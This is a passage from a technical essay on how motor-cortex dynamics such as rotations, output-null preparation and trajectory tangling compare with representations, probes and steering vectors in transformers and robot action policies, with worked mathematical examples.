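Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and their colleagues proposed that this early activity is the first stage of producing the movement. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* writes the proposal as the equation of the dynamical reading plus a second one for the muscles:

$$\tau\,\dot{r}(t) = h(r(t)) + u(t), \qquad \text{muscle activity}(t) = G(r(t)).$$

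Here $r$ is the population's firing rates, $h$ is the circuit's own dynamics, $u$ is outside input, and $G$ is the spinal cord's conversion of firing rates into muscle activity. Neither equation includes direction or speed, but neurons can still correlate with them because the activity produces a movement that has both.

*Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a pendulum, whose state is its position and velocity. If someone holds the pendulum in place and lets go, that starting state determines its motion afterwards. A push moves it onto a different path, and once the push ends, it follows its own dynamics again from its new state. In the dynamical view, preparing a movement is like choosing where to hold the pendulum, and starting the movement is like letting go.

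Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues reported in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012) that the correlation between the reaches a neuron prefers before a movement and those it prefers during it is nearly zero on average. The preferences should match if preparatory activity is a weak version of movement activity that grows until it crosses a threshold, as the older explanation holds. They don't have to match in a dynamical system, just as a pendulum's starting position helps determine its later velocity although the two are different quantities.

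If preparation sets the starting state, it should also happen when nobody makes the monkey wait. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* tested this with reaches that monkeys started on their own and with very fast, almost automatic ones. For a given direction, both kinds began with the same preparatory pattern as reaches made after an imposed delay. In the fastest reaches, this pattern came only a few tens of milliseconds before the movement pattern. These results fit the proposal well, though the preparatory state still contains information about the reach direction, as the population vector had already shown.

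### Rotations during reaching

Churchland and colleagues tested the proposal by looking for rotation in neural activity during reaches. Many animals produce rhythmic movements with neural activity that cycles, and a sum of a few oscillations can approximate many patterns of muscle activity. A reach is not rhythmic, so rotation during a reach would be more surprising and would suggest how the cortex builds its commands.

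Four monkeys saw a target on a screen, waited for a signal and then reached for it. Two made straight reaches at different speeds and distances, and the other two also made curved reaches around barriers. The recordings included 469 single neurons, captured one or a few at a time, and another 364 units from implanted electrode arrays. Each of the nine data sets covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach. The analysis averaged each neuron's firing rate over many repetitions of the same reach.

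To find rotations, the researchers developed a method called jPCA. It first subtracts the average response over all reaches, which leaves the activity that differs between them. Principal component analysis then finds the six directions in activation space along which this activity varies most. Let $x$ be the six coordinates along those directions. The next step is to find the matrix $M$ that best predicts how the coordinates change,

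$$\dot{x} = Mx,$$

under the condition that $M$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that $M^\top = -M$. This condition makes $\dot{x}$ perpendicular to $x$ at all times, so the state can turn around the origin but never move towards it or away from it. The matrix splits the six dimensions into three planes, each with its own speed of rotation. The last step plots the activity in the plane with the fastest one.

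In that plane, the activity rotated in the same direction for every reach, including opposite reaches and reaches that curved opposite ways. The rotation lasted about one to one and a half cycles, and its phase followed from the preparatory state. The plane accounted for 28% of the variance on average, and two or three planes, with rotations at different frequencies, together accounted for 50 to 70%. A skew-symmetric matrix can describe only rotation, so it is important that the restricted fit was nearly as good as the fit with an unrestricted matrix.

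The researchers ran the same analysis on simulated neurons tuned to velocity and speed, and others that followed a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither population showed consistent rotations, and neither did recorded muscle activity. A rotation requires two patterns that are a quarter of a cycle apart for every reach, so rises and falls in firing are not enough to produce one.

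Rotations differed in size between fast and slow reaches, but they were no faster in fast reaches. In one monkey, the fastest rotation ran at 1.4 cycles per second for fast reaches and 1.6 for slow ones, and in another at 1.9 and 2.1. This is hard to reconcile with a neural population that simply follows hand velocity, which changes more quickly in a fast reach.

The study also showed that two fixed-frequency rotations could reproduce the activity of the main shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the size and phase of both rotations were fitted separately for each reach. The result shows that the cortex could build muscle commands this way. Researchers still dispute whether the rotations reveal such a mechanism. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* challenges the analysis,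 and *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* offers a different explanation of the rotations.

### What a rotation does to a fixed direction

A rotation in two dimensions shows why this matters for steering. Let the state have coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let it turn twice per second:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -\omega x_2 + u_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = \omega x_1 + u_2, \qquad \omega = 2\pi \times 2 \approx 12.6 \text{ per second}.$$

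We can now shift the state by 1 along the first axis and compare it with what it would have been without the shift.

| Time after the kick | Difference along axis 1 | Difference along axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0625 s | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.125 s | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 s | −1 | 0 |
| 0.375 s | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 s | 1 | 0 |

A perturbation along axis 1 becomes a displacement along axis 2 after an eighth of a second, and after a quarter of a second it has the opposite of its original effect.

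A constant push is stranger still. If $u_1 = 12.6$ and $u_2 = 0$, the only point where the state can stay still is $(0, 1)$, because there the push and the rotation cancel. A state that starts at the origin now circles that point:

$$x_1 = \sin\omega t, \qquad x_2 = 1 - \cos\omega t.$$

The push along axis 1 has moved the centre of rotation along axis 2. The average of $x_1$ over a full turn hasn't changed.

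Linear probes still work perfectly on this system. If each neuron's rate is a fixed mixture of $x_1$ and $x_2$, a probe can recover both coordinates from two neurons with different mixtures, using the same weights at every moment. The dynamics are also linear, but the assumption that adding the vector for $x_1$ raises $x_1$ holds only for an instant.

An experimenter who knows the rotation can predict the failure and work around it. To raise $x_1$ an eighth of a second from now, they would push the state by −1 along axis 2. In a nonlinear network, the right push would also depend on the current state, and finding it requires other tools, such as an analysis of the network's fixed points, where the state doesn't change.

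### Preparing without moving

Preparatory activity can be strong, and some of the neurons involved send signals to the spinal cord, yet the arm stays still. One explanation is that the activity lies in an output-null space, a set of directions in which population activity can vary without changing the input to its targets. If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, $r_1 + r_2$, then raising one rate by 10 spikes per second and lowering the other by 10 leaves the muscle's input unchanged. The direction (1, −1) is therefore output-null, while (1, 1), which changes the sum, is output-potent. With 100 neurons and 10 muscles, a linear readout leaves at least 90 dimensions in which activity can vary without affecting the muscles.

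*The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* presents this idea as an alternative to a gate made of inhibitory neurons that would block the output until it was time to move. The study's recordings showed no such gate, though they could have missed a rare class of neurons that formed one.

The rotating system above can do both jobs. Suppose $x_1$ drives a muscle and $x_2$ does not. During preparation, a constant input of −12.6 along axis 1 holds the state at $(0, -1)$, where the muscle receives no command. When the input stops, the state rotates about the origin, and $x_1$ follows $\sin\omega t$, rising to 1 after an eighth of a second. Holding the state at $(0, -2)$ instead would make the command twice as strong. The activity during preparation therefore already contains information about the coming movement, along axis 2, which has no immediate effect on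 the muscle.

In this example, the direction determines the whole movement, but a researcher who added a vector in that direction to the controller's activations and checked only the next command would conclude that it has no effect.

The evidence for null-space preparation in the brain is mixed. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017) argues that the recordings offered in its support seem to contradict earlier results. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (Darlington and Lisberger, 2020) examines an area of the frontal cortex that helps the eyes follow a moving object. The changes in firing during preparation predicted the later eye movement, which Darlington and Lisberger count as evidence against a null space. They suggest that the area's output sets how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion, so the output has no effect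 until there is motion to follow. This is good evidence that the brain has more than one way to prepare without moving, but the area that helps control the eyes may not work like the one that controls the arm.

Another reason for caution comes from the circuit model in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, where preparatory activity briefly left the null space early on and the simulated hand drifted. Penalising early movement during training could keep the activity in the null space, but only if the model used continuous feedback rather than commands planned in advance.

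Null directions can also carry variables that are easy to name. *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program* studied animals stepping over obstacles and found that the largest activity patterns in motor cortex did not resemble muscle commands. The authors interpret these patterns as internal, output-null activity that the cortex uses to compute much smaller commands. Yet the largest pattern closely tracked the obstacle's approach, so activity that helps generate movement can also represent a variable.

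### Trajectory tangling

If a system's present state determines what it does next, two moments with nearly the same state should lead to nearly the same change. Abigail Russo and colleagues turned this into a measurement in 2018, called trajectory tangling:

$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\lVert \dot{x}(t) - \dot{x}(t') \rVert^2}{\lVert x(t) - x(t') \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

For each time $t$, the formula searches for another time $t'$ at which the state was similar but was changing very differently. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

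Two simple paths show the difference, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for both. On a circle of radius 1, nearby points move in almost the same direction, and $Q$ never exceeds about $\omega^2$. The figure of eight $(\sin\omega t, \sin 2\omega t)$ passes through the origin twice, with velocities $(\omega, 2\omega)$ and $(-\omega, 2\omega)$, so $Q$ reaches $4\omega^2/0.1 = 40\omega^2$. Without external input, a network's state at the crossing would not determine which branch it follows, and a little noise could send it down the wrong one.

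Muscle activity can cross itself freely because signals from elsewhere control the muscles. Russo and colleagues found that when monkeys turned a pedal by hand, tangling was often high in the muscles but stayed low in motor cortex. Saxena and colleagues found the same at eight speeds, from about 0.8 to 2.1 turns per second. They also trained 100 recurrent networks to produce the recorded muscle activity, with a constant input that set the speed. In all 96 networks that learned the task, the main activity followed an ellipse at each speed, and the ellipses for different speeds were stacked along another axis. The monkeys' neurons showed the same arrangement.

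The networks also fitted single neurons better than the muscles did, but by varying amounts. When one monkey pedalled forwards, the networks explained 41 to 55 percentage points more of the variation. The advantage was only 3 to 12 points when the same monkey pedalled backwards, and 5 to 14 points in the other monkey.

Saxena and colleagues pushed the networks' activity in chosen directions, which is rarely possible in a brain. A push along a muscle readout changed the output at once, but the effect soon faded without changing the rhythm. When they pushed the activity in the plane of the ellipse, the output barely changed at first, but the timing of the rhythm shifted permanently. The first direction therefore seems to control the movement if the output is measured immediately, even though only the second affects the output a few cycles later.

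Pedalling speed had its own direction in the monkeys' neural activity, but that direction accounted for less than 5% of the variance, so a method that looks only for the largest patterns could miss it. In the networks, the constant input selected which ellipse was stable, and activity pushed off an ellipse returned to it. A single push along the speed axis should therefore fade unless the input also changes. The ordering of the ellipses by speed also depended on that input. When each speed had an unrelated input vector, the networks still learned the task with low tangling, but neighbouring speeds no longer had neighbouring ellipses. Networks can thus produce the same behaviour with or without a neat linear axis for speed.

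*An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* points out that low tangling also requires more dimensions, because paths heading in different directions have to stay apart. The ellipses for forward and backward pedalling seem to cross when plotted in two dimensions, but they are well separated in a third. A motion network may therefore use many more dimensions than it has variables to control, even if it stores no extra concepts in them.

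Low tangling does not prove that an area generates the movement. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* found low tangling in both hemispheres when monkeys pedalled with one arm, although one hemisphere mainly drives that arm. The other hemisphere may take part through connections between the two, or it may only receive smooth signals.

### Layers as time in a language model

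In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) applied this approach to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A transformer has no activity that evolves by itself while it processes a token, so they treated successive layers as steps in time. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each passage, twice in each of the 32 layers, which gave 64 steps for each of the 4,096 units.

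Each unit's value correlated strongly with its value at the next step, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. The whole vector changed more in later layers. Fernando and Guitchounts then plotted each unit's value against its gradient, the rate at which it changed from step to step. The units traced loops, averaging 10.74 rotations over the 64 steps, compared with about zero when the layers were in random order.

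The strong correlations are not very surprising, because each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it. The rotations are also weaker evidence than they look. When a quantity rises, its gradient is positive, so its point on the plot moves right in the upper half, and when it falls the point moves left in the lower half, so any signal that goes up and down will trace loops. Shuffling the layers is a poor control because it destroys the continuity between neighbouring layers. A fairer comparison would use equally smooth random signals. The motor cortex analysis avoids the problem, since both of its axes are weighted sums of neurons and neither is the gradient of the other by construction.

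In a second experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts replaced the activations at a chosen layer with points from a two-dimensional grid and tracked how the later layers moved them. Because this is an intervention, it could in principle give stronger evidence than a plot. In their results, they report the best recovery after changes in the middle layers (7, 15 and 23), but in their discussion they say that self-correction is strongest in the lower layers. The replacement was also drastic, keeping only two dimensions of variation out of 4,096, and they acknowledge that a model may respond differently to subtler changes.

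The larger difficulty is the comparison between layers and time. In the pendulum, the same rule applies at every moment. In a transformer, each layer has its own weights, as Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, make explicit:

$$H^{(l+1)} = F^{(l)}(H^{(l)}).$$

The superscript on $F$ means that the rule changes from layer to layer. One layer may leave a state unchanged and the next may move it far away, so the state is not a resting point in the usual sense. Tangling also loses its meaning, because two layers can respond to the same vector in opposite ways without conflict. The state $H$ also includes a vector for every token in the text. The last token's vector does not determine its own next value, because attention brings in information from the other tokens.

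Treating depth as a sequence of steps is still useful for interventions. Nishikawa and colleagues switched off attention to other tokens from a chosen layer onwards in a small trained language model. The predictions generally changed less when they started at a later layer, although the pattern varied between tokens. They use the term "basin" when the output has settled in this way, but they define it only for the remaining layers and do not claim that the model has true attractors, which are states that activity would keep returning to.

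A network resembles motor cortex much more closely when it applies the same weights repeatedly. A recurrent controller does this at every time step, and a robot policy does it each time it receives a new camera image.

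## The view that directions exist but bend or depend on the action

A network can represent a movement variable along a direction that changes. The variable's values might lie along a curve, so that the direction in which the variable increases in activation space differs from point to point. Or the direction might depend on the action the robot is about to take. In both cases, as on the representational reading, a researcher can still recover the variable from the network's activity, but must also take into account where on the curve the activity is or which action comes next.

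### Variables that lie along a curve

The idea comes from research on language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) asked models from the Llama and Mistral families 49 questions about days of the week, such as which day comes two days after Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. At many layers, the activations for the starting day or month formed a circle in the plane where they varied most.

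Linear probes can read a position on a circle, as with reach direction in the four-neuron example, but no single vector moves the activity forward all the way around it. A vector that moves the activity from Monday towards Tuesday would move it backwards on the far side.

A circle in the activations does not prove that the model computes with it, since Engels and colleagues also found circles in GPT-2, an older model that fails at these questions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B got every month question right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when the count ran past December. If the model rotated along the circle to get its answers, four months after November would be as easy as four months after January. The pattern fits ordinary addition better, with the model often failing to subtract 12 at the end.

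*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that a model uses a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. The model represents this count on a curved manifold in a few dimensions. Attention heads then twist the manifold to estimate how much room is left, and the model arranges its estimates at right angles to each other, so that a linear boundary separates the cases where the line should break. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the activations. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

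Representing a quantity along a curve lets a linear readout single out a value in the middle of the range. On a straight line, a weighted sum is always largest at one end, so it can detect "more than 40 characters" but can't peak at exactly 40. On a circle, a weighted sum can peak at any point, depending on its weights. A robot policy could use this to detect that a joint is close to a particular angle.

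*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to break lines. A counting curve appears at about the time its predictions become accurate. Removing the part of activation space that holds the count has no effect early in training, but has a growing effect as the curve forms.

These studies concern text, but position and angle are also continuous, and Joseph and colleagues report a circular code for direction of motion in video models. Curves also complicate the use of sparse autoencoders, which may split a single curve into many narrow features. Gurnee and colleagues found such families of features along the counting manifold and compared them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

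### Adding coordinates to make a system linear

A network could also keep fixed directions by storing more variables than the physical system has. Control theorists call this lifting, or Koopman analysis, after B. O. Koopman's work in the early 1930s. Koopman showed that functions of a system's state can follow a linear rule even if the state itself doesn't, although this usually takes infinitely many functions. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe systems for which a few are enough. One of them is

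$$\dot{x} = ax, \qquad \dot{y} = b(y - x^2).$$

With $b = -3$ and $y = 0$, the rate of change of $y$ is 12 at $x = -2$, 0 at $x = 0$ and 12 at $x = 2$. A linear rule would give 12 at $x = 0$, the average of the values at $x = -2$ and $x = 2$, so this system is not linear in $x$ and $y$.

Now add a third coordinate, $z = x^2$. Its rate of change is $2x\dot{x} = 2ax^2 = 2az$, so all three coordinates follow a linear rule:

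$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ z \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & b & -b \\ 0 & 0 & 2a \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ z \end{pmatrix}.$$

For example, with $a = -1$ and $b = -3$, the state $x = 2$, $y = 1$ becomes $(2, 1, 4)$. The matrix gives $y$ the rate $-3 \times 1 + 3 \times 4 = 9$, and the original equation gives the same value, $-3(1 - 4) = 9$.

A network that stored $x$, $y$ and $x^2$ along three directions could therefore predict this system with linear dynamics. The third direction might puzzle a researcher, since $x^2$ can be computed from $x$, but it lets the network predict the next state as a weighted sum of the stored values.

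Lifting can also improve control. Brunton and colleagues compared two controllers on an unstable version of this system in which the controller pushes on $y$. One was designed in the three coordinates, and the other was a standard controller that treats the system as linear near its resting state. The lifted controller's total penalty, which combines distance from the resting state and effort, was about a third of the standard controller's.

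### Why lifting fails with several resting states

Many objects that a robot handles can come to rest in more than one way. A box lid can fall open or shut, and a cup can stand or lie on its side. A simple model of this is $\dot{x} = x - x^3$, which has resting states at −1, 0 and 1. The system moves to 1 from any positive starting point and to −1 from any negative one. If it starts at exactly 0, it stays there, like a lid balanced on its edge.

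Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023) prove in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* that a continuous lifting must map these resting states to the same point. Suppose a continuous function $F$ turns $x$ into coordinates that follow a linear rule. If a linear system's trajectories stay bounded, the distance between two of them never exceeds a fixed multiple of their initial distance. Compare a start at 0 with a start at a tiny positive number $\varepsilon$. The first trajectory stays at $F(0)$, and the second approaches $F(1)$. Because $F$ is continuous, a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes the initial distance as small as we like. The distance between $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ must therefore be smaller than any positive number, so $F(1) = F(0)$. Starting at $-\varepsilon$ instead gives $F(-1) = F(0)$.

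Their general theorem covers both resting states and repeating cycles. It requires more than one of them, but at most countably many, and every trajectory must stay in a bounded region. These conditions matter because several isolated resting states are not enough on their own to rule out a lifting, though researchers had previously claimed they were. Liu and colleagues point to a counterexample by Arathoon and Kvalheim in which some trajectories run off to infinity and a smooth, invertible lifting exists. A discontinuous lifting can also map different resting states to different points.

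Excluding the balancing point helps only partly. For nonzero $x$, the coordinate $w = x^{-2} - 1$ obeys the linear equation $\dot{w} = -2w$, but $w$ is 0 at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. It shows how close the lid is to coming to rest, but not whether the lid will end up open or shut.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to liftings that a neural network or another continuous method learns from data. If such a lifting distinguishes two resting states, it can no longer fit the data exactly once the samples are numerous enough and close enough together in time.

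This means that if a motion model's activations are a continuous function of the physical state, they cannot both distinguish an open lid from a shut one and follow a single linear rule that predicts the lid exactly. The model could instead use a different linear rule for each outcome, or a nonlinear rule. The theorem concerns exact prediction over unlimited time, so a policy that plans less than a second ahead might do well enough with an approximation.

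### Why actions break fixed directions

Actions cause a separate problem. If the controller in Brunton and colleagues' example pushes on $x$ instead of $y$, so that $\dot{x} = ax + u$, the extra coordinate changes at the rate

$$\dot{z} = 2x(ax + u) = 2az + 2xu.$$

A push of 1 adds 4 to this rate at $x = 2$ and subtracts 4 at $x = -2$. The push no longer has a fixed direction in the lifted space, because its effect depends on the state.

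Shang, Haseli and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* that, under mild conditions, a system has an exact lifting in which actions simply add a fixed vector only if a linear change of coordinates separates its variables into two groups. The first group contains all the nonlinearity and is unaffected by the actions, while the second responds to the actions linearly. If a system can't be separated in this way, adding more coordinates will not make a linear model arbitrarily accurate.

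The problem may not show up in the first step. Shang and colleagues give the example $x_{t+1} = x_t^2 + u_t$, where the action just adds to the next state. Two steps later, however, the state is

$$x_t^4 + 2x_t^2u_t + u_t^2 + u_{t+1},$$

so the effect of the first action depends on where the system started.

A robot arm has the same difficulty if its lifted coordinates include the position of the hand. Suppose a command $u$ turns a joint from the angle $\alpha$ to $\alpha + u$. The hand's position depends on the cosine of the new angle, which is

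$$\cos(\alpha + u) = \cos u\,\cos\alpha - \sin u\,\sin\alpha.$$

For a given command $u$, $\cos(\alpha+u)$ is a weighted sum of $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$, with weights $\cos u$ and $-\sin u$. Because these weights change with the command, it can't be written as a fixed weighted sum of $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$ plus a term for the command. If a network stores $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$ as directions, a separate linear probe for each command can predict where the hand will go.

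### Probes for the result of an action

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, build a general theory around this kind of probe. They start from a quantity of interest $\psi$, such as the height of a mug, which is a function of the physical state $x$. An ordinary probe estimates its current value. Jeong and colleagues ask instead what the value will be after the robot carries out a sequence of actions $\mathbf{u}$. If $F_{\mathbf{u}}(x)$ is the state after those actions, linear probing in their sense means that

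$$\psi(F_{\mathbf{u}}(x)) = \lambda(x) \cdot \gamma_\psi(\mathbf{u}),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the network's activation vector and $\gamma_\psi(\mathbf{u})$ is the direction along which to read it. The activations depend only on the state, and the direction depends only on the actions. If the robot does nothing, this reduces to an ordinary probe with a single direction.

To turn a sequence of actions into a direction, they use its path signature, a list of integrals that summarise the sequence. Consider a robot that drives at speed $v(t)$ and turns at rate $\omega(t)$ for one second. The simplest entries are totals, such as the distance driven:

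$$S^1 = \int_0^1 v(t)\,dt.$$

Later entries record the order of events. The entry for turning followed by driving is

$$S^{21} = \int_0^1 \left(\int_0^{t_2} \omega(t_1)\,dt_1\right) v(t_2)\,dt_2,$$

which multiplies the speed at each moment by how far the robot has already turned. If the robot turns at rate 1 for half a second and then drives at speed 1 for half a second, $S^{21}$ is 0.25. If it drives first and turns afterwards, $S^{21}$ is 0, although the total distance and the total turn are the same. The second robot ends up facing a new direction, but the turn has no effect on where it stands.

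### A robot on a plane

Jeong and colleagues work through such a robot as an example. Its heading $\theta$ is small, so that its sideways position $p_y$ changes at the rate $\theta v$, while its heading changes at the rate $\omega$. The sideways position after the actions is then exactly

$$p_y + \theta S^1 + S^{21} = (p_y, \theta, 1) \cdot (1, S^1, S^{21}).$$

The first vector describes the state and the second describes the actions.

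Suppose the robot starts at $p_y = 0$ with heading 0.2 and turns at rate 0.5 for one second. If it drives forwards at speed 1, then $S^1 = 1$ and $S^{21} = 0.25$, so its sideways position becomes $0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45$. If it drives backwards at the same speed, both entries change sign and it ends at −0.45. An ordinary probe doesn't take the action as input, so its output is the same in both cases. If both actions are equally likely, the best prediction it can make is 0.

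A probe that adds one number for the state and another for the action also fails, because it would predict the same gap between driving forwards and backwards for every heading. The gap is 0.9 for the first heading. If the robot starts with heading −0.2, driving forwards takes it to $-0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05$ and driving backwards to −0.05, so the gap is only 0.1. The prediction has to multiply properties of the state by properties of the action, as the formula does with $\theta S^1$.

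### What the existence theorem covers

The planar robot needs only three coordinates, but other systems may need many more. Jeong and colleagues prove that for any finite set of quantities and any permitted error, some finite-dimensional representation $\lambda$ predicts all of them within that error, using weights that are linear in the signature. They construct $\lambda$ from the equations of motion. Its coordinates are the quantities, their rates of change under each action, the rates of change of those rates, and so on up to some order.

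This guarantee depends on conditions that robots do not always meet. The actions must enter the equations of motion linearly and stay within limits, the equations must be smooth enough to expand as power series, and the time horizon must be short compared with how quickly the motion changes. Grasping is hard to reconcile with the smoothness condition because the contact force appears abruptly when the fingers touch the object.

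The number of dimensions can also be very large. For a robot with seven action values, the construction uses 73 coordinates per quantity up to the second order. The proof's error bound is multiplied by a fixed factor $q$ with each further order. If $q$ is one half and the bound's other constant is 1, guaranteeing an error of about 0.002 takes nine orders and more than 153 million coordinates. A given system may need far fewer, as the planar robot does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

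More importantly, the theorem shows that a suitable representation could exist, not that training produces one, and Jeong and colleagues don't assume that it does. Existence alone is also a weak constraint, because on a bounded range of states and actions, any continuous function of the two can be approximated by a long enough sum of products, each multiplying a function of the state by a function of the action. It would be more surprising if a trained network needed only a short sum, and only an experiment can show whether one does.

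### Steering by changing which actions are likely

Jeong and colleagues' definition of linear steering requires that, in a given state, adding more of some vector never lowers the expected value of $\psi$ after the policy acts. The vector can differ between states, and one that leaves the expected value unchanged also qualifies. This is much weaker than requiring a single steering vector, which is what researchers usually look for in language models.

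They prove that a direction found by probing can also steer a policy that chooses a sequence of actions with probability proportional to $\mu(\mathbf{u})\,e^{\lambda \cdot S(\mathbf{u})}$, where $\mu$ is a fixed preference among actions and $S(\mathbf{u})$ is the signature. Adding $\alpha$ times the probe's direction for the current state multiplies the relative probability of each sequence by $e^{\alpha\psi}$, where $\psi$ is the outcome of that sequence, so sequences with higher outcomes become more likely.

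For the planar robot, suppose the policy initially chooses between +0.45 and −0.45 with equal probability. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ multiplies the odds of +0.45 by $e^{0.9} \approx 2.5$. Its probability rises to 71%, and the expected sideways position rises from 0 to about 0.19. The expected position increases with $\alpha$ at a rate equal to the variance of the position, so it never decreases. The rate approaches zero as the policy becomes certain of one action, and the position can never exceed 0.45.

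Jeong and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 671 possible sequences, in which the robot turned one way and then back. The expected sideways position rose from 0 to 0.134 at strength 4 and 0.255 at strength 8, before levelling off at 0.688, the furthest any sequence could reach. The simulated policy was built to satisfy the assumption, so the simulation checks the algebra but provides no evidence about trained policies.

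### Tests on a trained robot policy

For a trained policy, Jeong and colleagues used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous commands instead of tokens. A small nonlinear network, the action head, turns the last layer's activations into eight successive commands at once. The simulated task was to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right one. They recorded 788 states from 50 starting layouts. At 404 of these states, they had the robot try the policy's own sequence of commands and 31 variations on it. They then fitted several probes and tested them on held-out episodes.

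The simplest probe estimates a mug's current height and uses that estimate as its prediction for the height after the actions. For the white mug, its $R^2$ is 0.96 for the current height but only 0.64 for the height after the actions, compared with 0.95 for the action-conditioned probe. The probes between these two in complexity help explain the difference.

| Probe | White mug's height afterwards | Other mug's height afterwards | Change in one horizontal coordinate of the other mug |
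|---|---|---|---|
| Current value only | 0.64 | 0.62 | – |
| Adds a fixed direction for the change | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Also adds a term for the action, the same in every state | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Direction depends on the action | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement for the heights comes from adding a fixed direction for the expected change, which uses no information about the action. This works because the policy's actions depend on its activations and the other sequences were variations on those actions, so the activations alone are enough to roughly predict what happens next. The height results are weak evidence that directions depend on the action, because an ordinary probe trained to predict the future height does nearly as well.

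The last column is more convincing. A probe needs the action as an input to predict how the second mug moves horizontally, and it does considerably better if the action's effect can vary with the state. More flexible nonlinear probes improved the predictions of change by at most about 0.03. For the position of the robot's hand, letting the effect vary made no difference. This makes sense because the commands are displacements of the hand, so they have much the same effect everywhere.

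### Steering through the action head

Jeong and colleagues then kept the physical state fixed and changed the activations that the action head receives. This let them calculate the new commands without running the language model again, and simulate the result. They compared three ways of turning a probe into a steering vector. The first used the direction for a quantity's current value, and the second used the action-conditioned probe's direction for the policy's own commands.

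The third also took the action head into account. Changing the activations changes the commands, which in turn change the outcome. The probe describes how the outcome depends on the commands' signature, but not how the commands depend on the activations. To find that, they nudged the activations along each of 32 directions and recomputed the commands. Let $z$ be the activations in these coordinates, let $J$ be the matrix of the resulting changes in the signature, and let $\lambda_\psi$ be the probe's weights for the signature in the current state. The steering vector is then

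$$z_\psi = J^\top \lambda_\psi,$$

which is the direction in which the predicted outcome rises fastest.

They tested seven quantities, including the mugs' heights and their distances from the plates, in 20 states each. The vector computed using the action head raised the quantity almost steadily in 138 of the 140 states. It was also nearly parallel to the best direction they could find by trying small changes in the simulator.

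The other vectors mostly worked less well. Changing the steering from its strongest negative to its strongest positive setting raised the white mug by 12.9 millimetres with the action head's vector, but by only 2.1 with the plain action-conditioned probe. The direction for the current value lowered the mug by 2.2 millimetres. A direction of the same type also moved the mug 11.3 millimetres away from its plate, when the aim was to bring it closer. Perhaps the policy corrects for an error in its estimate of the mug's position, though Jeong and colleagues did not test this.

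This is good evidence that the direction encoding a variable may not be the one that controls it, but weaker evidence that the network stores steering directions. The vector has to be recalculated in every state, and any smooth action head has a direction of steepest increase wherever its commands affect the outcome. The changes were also small, at most 4% of the length of the activation vector, and Jeong and colleagues chose states in which the candidate actions made a large difference. A more informative result is that a simple probe predicted the physics well enough to find the same direction as the simulator.

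The vector also worked in closed loop, where they recalculated it each time the policy planned new commands. In one episode, the hand was 11.8 centimetres from the white mug after 2.4 seconds without steering, 9 when they steered towards it, and 20 when they steered away from it. When they steered towards the yellow-and-white mug instead, the hand came 2.8 centimetres closer to that mug but still headed for the white one first.

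All the trained-policy results come from this one model and task, and Jeong and colleagues consider them mainly a proof of concept. Testing the same probes on tasks with different objects would show whether the action-dependent directions are general or specific to these two mugs.

### Speed as the pace of neural activity

Motor cortex may also carry a variable that has no direction of its own. In *Motor cortex latent dynamics encode spatial and temporal arm movement parameters independently*, Colins Rodriguez, Perich and colleagues (2024) analysed 13 recordings from three monkeys. Each recording covered 24 to 95 neurons or small groups of neurons. The monkeys moved a cursor to a series of randomly placed targets, so their reaches varied in direction and duration.

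The researchers sorted the reaches into eight directions and four durations, from 200 to 600 milliseconds, and averaged the neural activity for each combination. They then tested whether the activity during slower reaches follows a different path through activation space or the same path more slowly.

The activity followed different paths for reaches in different directions, and the paths were further apart when the directions differed more. Duration had little effect on the path. The researchers stretched or compressed the activity to the same length, then measured how well one path predicted another. For reaches in the same direction but with different durations, the average $R^2$ was 0.64. Two halves of the data for the same direction and duration reached only 0.72, so duration accounts for little of the mismatch. For different directions, the score was −0.33, which is worse than predicting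 the average.

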